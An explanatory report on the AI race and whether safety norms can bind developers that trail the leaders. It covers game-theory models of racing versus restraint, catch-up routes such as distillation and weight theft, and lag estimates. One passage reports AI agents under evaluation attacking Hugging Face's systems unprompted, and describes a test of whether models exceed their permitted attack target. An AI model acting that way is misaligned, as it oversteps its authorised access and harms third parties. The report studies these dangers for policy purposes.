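# The AI race and safety norms: whether developers behind the leaders can be bound, and whether only careful companies will build the most powerful systems

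## Who builds the most capable AI, and what counts as a safety norm

The AI race is the competition among companies, and among the countries they work in, to build the most capable artificial intelligence first. A safety norm is a practice that others expect a developer to follow in order to reduce serious harm, whether the expectation comes from custom, a promise or law. The race and safety norms conflict because each developer gains by being first, and testing a model properly, or holding back one that fails, can take weeks in which a rival moves ahead.

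### The leaders and the companies behind them

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. The three leaders in December 2026 are all American: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it; and Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes the Gemini models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks models by test results, and in mid-November it had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon close behind.

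The ranking depends on the measure. On Arena, a website where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google's models held the top three places in the week of November 16, Meta's Muse Wonder came fourth and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. IT之家 warned that such votes reflect taste rather than tested ability. Tests are the better guide for questions of safety, since people's liking for an answer doesn't show whether the model could break into a computer network.

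A follower is any developer behind the leaders, whatever its size or country. The nearest followers include some very large American companies, such as Meta, Amazon (which released its model Ergo on December 1) and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, formerly xAI). They have their own money and data centers, and the line between them and the leaders is not sharp. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, for example, counted SpaceXAI among the four biggest AI laboratories.

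In China, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent and Xiaomi all train large models, and most of these companies publish at least some of their models for anyone to download. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the strongest so far. When Moonshot unveiled it in October, it scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). OpenAI retook the lead within a month by releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, so "leader" only describes a company's position on a given date.

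Smaller firms compete on speed and price. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* lists the Canadian company Cohere and the French company Mistral among the makers of the fastest or cheapest models, but not among the makers of the most capable. Cohere and Meta are both behind the leaders, although a rule that fits one could be pointless or ruinous for the other.

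### What it takes to train a frontier model

A model of this kind is a set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which computers adjust over weeks or months until the model predicts text and code well. Engineers then train it further on tasks and feedback so that it follows instructions and can carry out long jobs. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has three trillion parameters, by giving its July model, Kimi K3, more of this later training.

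Building the most capable AI takes data, skilled staff and, above all, compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points to more than a decade of evidence for "scaling laws", the pattern in which capability rises regularly with computing power. He treats them as the main reason to expect further rapid progress. If the pattern holds, a developer with far fewer chips starts at a disadvantage that clever methods can only partly make up.

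*AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at $895 billion, against annualized revenue of $81 billion, and OpenAI's at $750 billion, against about $70 billion. Each company has promised to spend roughly eleven times its annualized revenue. Only firms that investors expect to grow enormously, or that own another very profitable business, as Google and Meta do, can sign contracts on that scale. Staff and data narrow the field further. Experienced researchers are scarce, and records of how millions of customers use a product, unlike public text, are not open to everyone.

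These barriers are highest for a company that wants to be first. A follower can read published methods, hire people who have done the work before, and train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation.

### Open weights, leads, pacing and self-improvement

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses the term in much the same way. A closed model stays on servers that its developer or a partner controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, refuse requests and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses those powers over every downloaded copy, but does not thereby reveal how the model was trained. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included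 the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

A lead is the time a follower needs to match what a leader can do today. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured it by taking an open-weight model's score and counting back to the day a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind by this measure, and Amazon's Ergo about six. The method compares only public models, and Raschka noted that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The true lead could therefore be longer.

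Recursive self-improvement means AI doing a growing share of the work of building more capable AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that since about the summer of 2026 it had become the main cause of a sharp acceleration across the industry. A leader's best model is then also a tool for making the next one, so a company that delays using such a model may fall behind by more than the length of the delay.

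Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up. As Amodei uses the word, training continues, but companies take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. The heads of several leading companies endorsed the idea in September, but they have yet to show that they mean the same thing by "slow".

### What safety norms ask for

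Lists of good practice overlap heavily, though their wording varies. Amodei's June 2026 proposal is among the more concrete and starts with testing for dangerous abilities. A qualified outside party would test every model above a compute threshold in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. In a cyberattack test, the tester might give the model a piece of software and see whether it can find a flaw and write a working attack.

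Some tests measure conduct instead of ability. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that act on their own over many steps, attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a very hard or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 Astra* that its older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time with its usual safeguards off, and that GPT-6 Astra never did. Because OpenAI designed the test to catch a failure it already knew about, the result is much stronger evidence about that failure than about new ones.

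Partly for this reason, proposals now go beyond tests that a company runs on itself. One proposal is to use embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting access to a company, much like an employee's. Amodei compared this to bank supervision, where officials work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee. He committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for rivals.

Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model without paying to train it and without the safeguards that surrounded it. Securing the weights includes strictly limiting access and hiring people to look for ways to break in. This also serves a leading developer's commercial interest, since a theft could quickly erase its lead.

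Companies should also monitor their own use of their models. A developer's staff use a new model to write code and run experiments well before its public release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were undergoing an evaluation at the time. A check only at release would have come too late. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan would therefore examine the training process as well as finished models.

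Reporting incidents lets other developers and governments learn from a failure while it is still small. Companies have an obvious reason to keep quiet, so the June proposal would require prompt reports in the same four areas.

Companies give up the most when they follow the norm of holding back a model that fails. They lose revenue, and perhaps their position, over a risk that outsiders may doubt. Under the June proposal, the government could block or reverse a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. The government has already shown that it can act without such a law. The Center for American Progress, a policy institute, described how the Trump administration used export controls that same month to force two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, out of public access.

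Developers usually set out their version of these practices in a safety framework, a company's published rules on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. California, New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* cites voluntary commitments to the White House and work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests models.

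The most prominent promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary, one-page document that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. They include all the leaders and two followers. Amazon and Cohere did not sign, and no Chinese developer did.

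### Two questions, and three claims to keep apart

Can anyone hold trailing developers to the safety practices that some leaders accept? Does competition make it more or less likely that only careful companies will build the most powerful systems?

How long a leading developer can take extra care without losing its lead depends on how far ahead it is and whether the same safety rules bind its followers. Suppose a leader is 90 days ahead and spends 30 extra days on safety with each new model, while a follower spends none. The lead falls to 60 days after one model and 30 after two, and is gone after the third. It would shrink more slowly if the follower learned from the leader's releases, since delaying them would also slow the follower somewhat. But the basic constraint remains, and Amodei, the most prominent advocate of pacing, concedes it. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by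 as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that, Chinese projects that have not slowed would pull ahead.

Arguments about the race often mix up three claims: that the leaders are careful, that only the leaders can build the most powerful systems, and that the followers can be bound by safety norms. Any of them could be true while the others are false. If the leaders are careful but a dozen companies can build the same systems a few months later, the leaders' care delays the danger by a few months. Rules for followers don't address the danger if only the leaders can build these systems and the leaders are careless.

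Whether the leading companies are careful is open to dispute. On the day of the White House signing, as Basu recounted, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Amodei says Anthropic has had similar but less severe incidents. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that commercial pressure feeds a race to the bottom but pointed out that the man proposing to slow the race runs the company that is winning it. His objection is a good reason to judge companies by what outsiders can check, though it does not show that the proposal is wrong.

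The cost of compute suggests that very few developers can build the most powerful systems, though Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that the number is larger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) starts from a world in which a sizable number of actors can build powerful AI, and concludes that how they build it matters enormously. His strategy depends on careful companies influencing the rest, which is much harder to show than that one company is careful.

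Whether safety norms can bind the developers behind the leaders is the least settled of the three questions. Some of these developers' senior staff would welcome limits. The chief scientists of Meta AI and of Thinking Machines, a smaller American developer, were among the 1,171 employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) in July, though they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world still lacks the technical and governance tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

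## How a race lowers spending on safety, and when rivals can cooperate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less cautious rivals. Researchers can use game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how much safety a company gives up under given conditions and which conditions would let rivals slow down together.

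### A race that one team wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which measures how good it is at building AI, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

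A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the degree to which the team dislikes a rival's safe win. The team doesn't mind who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The follower can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ, which makes up for its weaker capability. If it goes just below that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of almost exactly s − Δ. If it holds back, the leader wins, and the follower can expect (1 − e)s, the chance of a safe outcome times the value it puts on the leader's success. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut as long as

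s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which rearranges to s ≤ Δ/e.

So the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is at least as large as e. If it were more careful than this, it would lose the race to a follower that takes greater risks. Being less careful would add danger without any benefit. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own.

Let Δ be 0.2 and e be 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could cut its own safety to just under 0.8, win, and expect a payoff of about 0.8 instead of 0.5. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, where the follower expects 0.2 whether it undercuts or not. The chance of disaster is then 0.6. If e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.8.

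This hurts the follower too. In the first example, if the leader had been free to choose complete safety, the two teams would have ended up with 1 and 0.5. Instead they get 0.4 and 0.2, because the follower has no way to promise that it won't undercut the leader on safety.

### More teams, and more knowledge about them

To study more than two teams, Armstrong and colleagues drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race, and a low µ means that skimping on safety does. They then compared three states of knowledge. With µ set to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

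| What the teams know | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 67% | 83% |

The top row is the easiest to derive. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it also makes its own AI more dangerous in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance at s = µ/(en), so safety falls as the number of teams or their enmity grows.

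Adding teams makes matters worse in every case in the table, but in the model it can help if teams know only their own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field.

More surprisingly, knowing more about capability can make the race riskier. Two moderately hostile teams that know nothing choose complete safety, while the same teams with full knowledge run a 42% risk. A team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has no special reason to take extra risks. But the teams in the model race only once and can't make promises, so they can't use information to check whether a rival is keeping one. The result is therefore a poor argument against embedded evaluators, whose main use would be to check promises.

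The model also assumes that a single winner takes everything. Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that competition between the United States and China has no finish line, because AI knowledge leaks and a lead soon fades. They accept that recursive self-improvement could make a lead last, but doubt that it would compound fast enough. If they are right, cutting corners gains a developer less than the model assumes, though a developer that believes in a finish line will still behave as if there were one.

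The other assumption is that a disaster hurts everyone equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a model of a race over many rounds, the risk instead falls only on the developer that ignored safety. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that customers find out and refuse the product. Both models describe a faulty commercial product better than a catastrophe, which would hurt careful and careless companies alike.

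*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts them toward speed. Beyond a critical number of firms, each one races even though it expects reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Firms do this because, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's policy school, a firm that stays out would suffer any catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

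*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the total danger of catastrophe before a laboratory accepts it. In the paper's model, each laboratory chooses how much of its compute to devote to making its AI more capable, and a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. When one rule binds every laboratory, the required reduction is 0.25%, which reflects the ordinary cost of waiting for profits. For one of three racing laboratories, it is 8.3%. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 come from the contest for commercial leadership.

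In this example, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates engineering to AI that outperforms the best human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule for all three lengthens the transition to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. With two racing laboratories the chance is 53%, and with four or five it is 81%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The figures therefore illustrate how the incentives combine and should not be read as estimates of the actual danger.

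Gan's setting suggests why followers matter. Under it, a one-year head start multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating a rival by only 2.5. A follower three months behind would still have odds of about four to five of beating the leader, so the leader could hardly ignore it.

### Slowing down alone, or under a rule

The models differ on what happens when one company slows down by itself. According to UChicago Harris, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too if the prize for winning is large enough compared with what a laboratory is worth without it, and otherwise they speed up. The prize must be more than three times that worth with three laboratories, and more than eight times with four. In Gan's main example, a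 large slowdown by one laboratory makes the others slow down too, but only part of the way.

A rule for everyone avoids this uncertainty, though its form matters. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) models two firms whose products become better and safer the longer they work on them. The first to release takes the larger share of the market, so both release too early. A minimum quality standard set at the right level fixes this, but a compulsory wait between announcing a finished model and releasing it makes things worse. If the firms would have released in month 12 and the law imposes a three-month wait, they freeze their models in month 9 and still release them in month 12, with three months' less work in them. This result depends on Qi's assumption that work stops at the announcement, so it doesn't apply to a wait during which developers keep testing and repairing the model.

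### Promises that rivals can enforce themselves

AI companies compete again with every new model, so each can make its future conduct depend on what the others do now. Suppose that in each period two companies either keep to a shared limit or break it. A company's payoff is 5 if it alone breaks the limit (T), 3 if both keep to it (R), 1 if both break it (P), and 0 if it alone keeps to it. In a single period, each company gets more by breaking the limit, whether its rival keeps to it (5 rather than 3) or breaks it (1 rather than 0). But if both break it, each gets 1 when it could have had 3, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

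Now let the periods continue without a known end. Each company keeps to the limit as long as the other does, and races forever after any breach, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next period, and it also allows for the chance that no next period comes. Restraint forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is the better choice, or at least no worse, when

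δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, restraint is worth at least as much as cheating when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. For a company with a δ of 0.9, restraint is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14.

Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. If a breach goes undetected for k periods, the cheater collects T in each of them before the punishment starts, so δ^k must meet the threshold. When δ is 0.9, δ^6 is about 0.53 and δ^7 is about 0.48, so the rival has to detect the breach within six periods. Restraint is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if detection takes six periods and 30.9 if it takes seven, so the promise no longer holds at seven.

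Even detecting cheating quickly doesn't help if the victim can no longer respond. Suppose that one period of cheating has a probability q of giving the cheater a permanent lead, so that it collects 5 in every later period. Restraint then requires δ(1 − q) to be at least 0.5. With δ at 0.9, restraint fails once q exceeds about 44%, or about 9% if the permanent winner collects 20 a period instead of 5. If one breach always decides the race, no amount of patience helps, because the victim can never punish the cheater. Recursive self-improvement makes this a practical worry, since the first developer to use a much better model in its own research might gain a permanent lead.

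### When each would stop if the other did

A shared danger can change the game itself. Suppose that racing alone carries a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves the racer with nothing. Its payoff of 5 shrinks to an expected 2. Leave the other payoffs as they were for simplicity, and the two games compare as follows:

| What a company and its rival do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
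| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| The company races, the rival holds back | 5 | 2 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| The company holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

The second game, the stag hunt, is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while any one of them can leave to catch a hare. In this game, each company prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. A company will therefore hold back without any threat of punishment if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With these payoffs, the rival must seem at least 50% likely to hold back.

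Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma, arguing that racing raises the risk of catastrophe, that its rewards may be smaller than they look, and that it provokes opponents into racing too. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) begins with remarks from the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The remarks fit a stag hunt but don't establish one, because each side in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers joint restraint to joint racing, though it would most like to race while the other holds back.

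In Fudenberg and Koh's July model, two firms advance their technology at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. The danger depends on the more advanced firm and lasts only while that firm keeps advancing. When the danger is low compared with the profits from progress, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the danger is high, a firm wants to stop if its rival stops. If each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point, where the gain from getting slightly ahead no longer justifies the risk.

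This cooperation can fail if firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. In one worked example, racing until disaster becomes a stable outcome if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, although outcomes in which the firms stop remain possible.

Faster news about a rival can make restraint harder when firms doubt each other. The same paper considers firms that each suspect their rival will never stop racing. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop. A plan to stop together then breaks down if the average delay in the news falls below roughly 2.3 units, because each firm would rather keep racing until it has seen the other stop. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay falls below about 0.56, so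 neither approach works at delays between those two values.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, named five conditions that favor cooperation, without building a formal model: trust that others will cooperate, a large shared benefit if they do, a small loss for a company that cooperates alone, a small gain from exploiting a cooperator, and a large shared harm if nobody cooperates. Apart from trust, each corresponds to one of the payoffs above, so the repeated game gives a rough idea of how much a change would help. Cutting the gain from exploiting a cooperator from 5 to 4 lowers the minimum δ needed for cooperation from a half to a third. Raising the shared benefit of cooperation from 3 to 4 instead lowers it to a quarter. They also recommended joint work on safety research and more outside oversight, which could change several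 of these conditions at once.

### Whether better safety methods slow the race

In Gan's model, faster progress in safety research makes the race less dangerous, but the laboratories undo part of the benefit by racing harder. If safety knowledge accumulates 25% faster and nobody changes speed, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 63%. But because each month of haste is now less dangerous, the three laboratories raise the share of compute they spend on capability from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. When Gan instead requires every laboratory to spend 25% of its compute on safety, up from 5%, they spend the remaining 75% on capability, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54%. That leaves no compute for serving customers. The model is tilted toward racing in this respect, because the laboratories' goals don't include revenue from customers.

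Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result with different assumptions. Two firms can speed up, slow down and start again. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of the firms' top speed, and the danger is zero as long as neither firm's technology gets ahead of it. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Suppose that getting ahead of safety brings a constant rate of disaster:

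- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and no stable arrangement of the kind studied keeps them at the safe pace.
- Between that value and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and unconditional racing is not.

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1, and a disaster rate of 0.9 falls between them. If safety research speeds up so that g reaches 0.9, the boundaries drop to 0.1 and 0.2. The same disaster rate is then above both, so pacing is now stable and racing isn't.

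The two models differ in what they assume better safety lets a firm do. In the September model, progress is safe up to a limit. Faster safety research raises that limit faster, so a firm that respects it gives up less growth. Gan's model has no safe limit, so extra safety knowledge only lowers the danger at every speed, and laboratories use some of that benefit to go faster. Developers haven't agreed on how to measure where a safe limit lies, so for now Gan's result seems the better warning.

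Fudenberg and Koh also considered models that a company uses internally before anyone outside knows of them. When danger is moderate, firms keep pacing only if this hidden period is short enough. If safety advances at half the firms' top speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work, and keeps it after its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could shorten the hidden period by reporting on internal progress. When danger is very low, such reports wouldn't help, because racing beats pacing even when firms can fully see each other's progress.

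### Technology in return for restraint

A leader might also offer a follower something for staying out of the most dangerous work, but money is awkward for this purpose. If the leader pays all at once, the follower can take the money and race anyway. If the leader pays in installments, it has an incentive to stop once it is too far ahead for the follower to catch up, and a follower that foresees this won't agree to the deal.

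*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a deal between rival states in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and, in exchange, the follower gives up one line of research. The shared discoveries keep the follower close enough to threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. The deal can work even when neither side can fully check on the other.

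A deal in which the follower stays out of the race works only for some sizes of gap between leader and follower. When everyday advances in AI bring small benefits, a leader can persuade a follower to stay out if the follower is far enough behind. When those benefits are larger and being first also matters a great deal, the follower must be close enough to force the leader into a deal. Under some conditions, the gap must fall in a middle range. The draft's historical parallel is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power. The parallel is looser for AI because the shared knowledge might help with both permitted and forbidden research.

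Gan considers the extreme case of sharing, in which every laboratory immediately publishes each finding about capability. None could get ahead, and each laboratory's research would advance the whole field, so they would choose the same slow pace as under a common rule. If laboratories delay publishing or withhold any research, part of the race returns. Gan leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings without joining the arrangement. This omission matters because foreign developers are among the followers hardest to bind.

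### People in an experimental race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closest to a test. In the experiment, 338 people played a race game in pairs. In each round a player chose safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied the race, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

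The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60%, and a separate measure of their taste for risk didn't predict their choices. In further analysis, the researchers found that the odds of a player choosing unsafe development were 80 to 90% higher if their rival had done so in the previous round. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this pattern was weaker and was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

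The researchers looked for these patterns after seeing the first results, so a new experiment would have to confirm them. The players' response to a rival's unsafe move fits the idea that caution depends on what others do. But the players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment leaves out the shared catastrophe that is central to most of the models. They also played for only a few minutes and had no board, investors or regulator.

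No one has yet checked any of these models against the conduct of real AI developers. Doing so would require dated records of what each company spent on safety, how large it thought its lead was, and what it knew about its rivals when it decided to release or hold back an AI model. With such records, researchers could see whether rivals slow down after one company does. Gan's model and that of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues can make opposite predictions about this.

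## How developers behind the leaders catch up

In the simplest race model, a leader can be more cautious the further ahead it is. Its followers can catch up through cheaper training, published research, hiring, distillation, theft, and building on weights another developer released. Most of these routes reuse work that someone else has paid for.

### Methods, papers and people

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. One is a design called a mixture of experts, which uses only some of a model's parameters on each token (a word or piece of a word). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion per token. Training a language model takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters used per token and D is the number of tokens in the training text. For Qwen3-235B, trained on about 36 trillion tokens, this gives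 4.8 × 10²⁴ operations, which matches the figure in Epoch AI's data. Using every parameter on every token would take more than ten times as many operations, but it would probably also produce a better model, so the saving at equal capability is probably less than tenfold.

The same data show that models have improved with almost no increase in compute. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 and its V3.2 of December 2025 each took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, yet V3.2 scored four points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Four points is half the average gap between the best open-weight and closed models in 2026.

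Published research spreads training methods to other developers. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but explained little about the training. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later with a paper that described a way to train such a model, so other developers no longer had to guess. The method is to give the model problems whose answers a program can check, reward the correct answers, and repeat.

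Leaders have become more careful about what they reveal. METR, an outside evaluator, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Such redactions may protect a lead, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check the leader.

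Employees who move between developers bring knowledge that papers leave out, especially about which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded both Anthropic and Thinking Machines, and in 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for a new laboratory. California, where all three leaders have their headquarters, does not enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Departing employees may not take confidential files, but they still remember which expensive ideas didn't work.

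### How distillation works

In the original method of distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. Developers of closed models rarely reveal these probabilities, so a follower usually trains the student on text the teacher generates.

The follower collects tasks, such as programming problems, and sends them to the leader's model (the teacher) through the ordinary paid service. It discards answers that fail a check, such as code that doesn't run, and trains its own model (the student) to predict the remaining answers token by token. The next batch includes the kinds of task that the student still fails. The follower can also have the teacher grade the student's attempts, and train the student to score higher.

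*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper that came with DeepSeek's model R1, compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Practice on checkable problems brought the model to 47% on a mathematics competition. Training it instead on only about 800,000 examples written by R1 brought it to 73%, with far less computing. DeepSeek cautioned that going beyond the best existing models might still take stronger base models and more practice on checkable problems.

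In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day. In the same month Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Both companies based these claims on their own records. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for tighter chip controls, so it had a reason to stress how much followers depend on the leaders.

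The volumes are small compared with a full training run. If an exchange averaged 2,000 tokens, Moonshot's share would be about 7 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the 15.5 trillion it trained Kimi K2 on. Distillation therefore can't replace the first, most expensive stage of training. It helps in the later stages, where DeepSeek found in an experiment that a modest number of good examples can change a model a great deal.

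### Theft and released weights

Stolen weights are easy to carry. At one byte per parameter, a three-trillion-parameter model takes up 3 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Meta's first Llama model leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. Stolen trade secrets take longer to use because the thief still has to build something with them. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them.

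A stolen model does not improve on its own, so the thief must train it further or steal a newer one to keep up with the leaders.

Developers can take the same shortcut legally by building on released weights. The American company Cursor built its programming model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it could spend its own compute on later training. When one follower releases its weights, many smaller developers can therefore get close to its level, including some that could never have paid for the first stage of training.

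### How far behind the followers are

The lags of three months for Kimi K3.1 Pro and six for Amazon's Ergo come from an Artificial Analysis index that uses the same scale over time. Kimi scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on September 1. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. Raschka explains that it had grown to 93 days by December 3 because no better open-weight model had appeared. A lag measured this way grows by one day each day and drops when a follower releases a better model.

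On Epoch AI's own index, the best open-weight models have been an average of four months behind the leading models since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier average. Mozilla estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means that they can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models can. If the best closed model succeeds at half of twelve-hour tasks, the best open one succeeds at half of tasks that take about seven hours.

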